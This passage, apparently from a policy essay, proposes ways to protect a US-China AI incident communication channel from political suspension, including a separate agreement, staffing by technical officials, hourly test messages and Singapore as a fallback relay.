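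An AI incident channel would be easy to withhold for the same reason, since Beijing could close it to protest against new chip controls. Setting it up under a separate agreement would give it some protection. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would go on giving notice of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The United States and China could also leave the AI channel to technical staff, so that it didn't depend on ministerial meetings that either government could cancel, and require an automatic test message every hour. Both sides would then notice if messages stopped, and a third country such as Singapore could agree in advance to pass on warnings if that happened.
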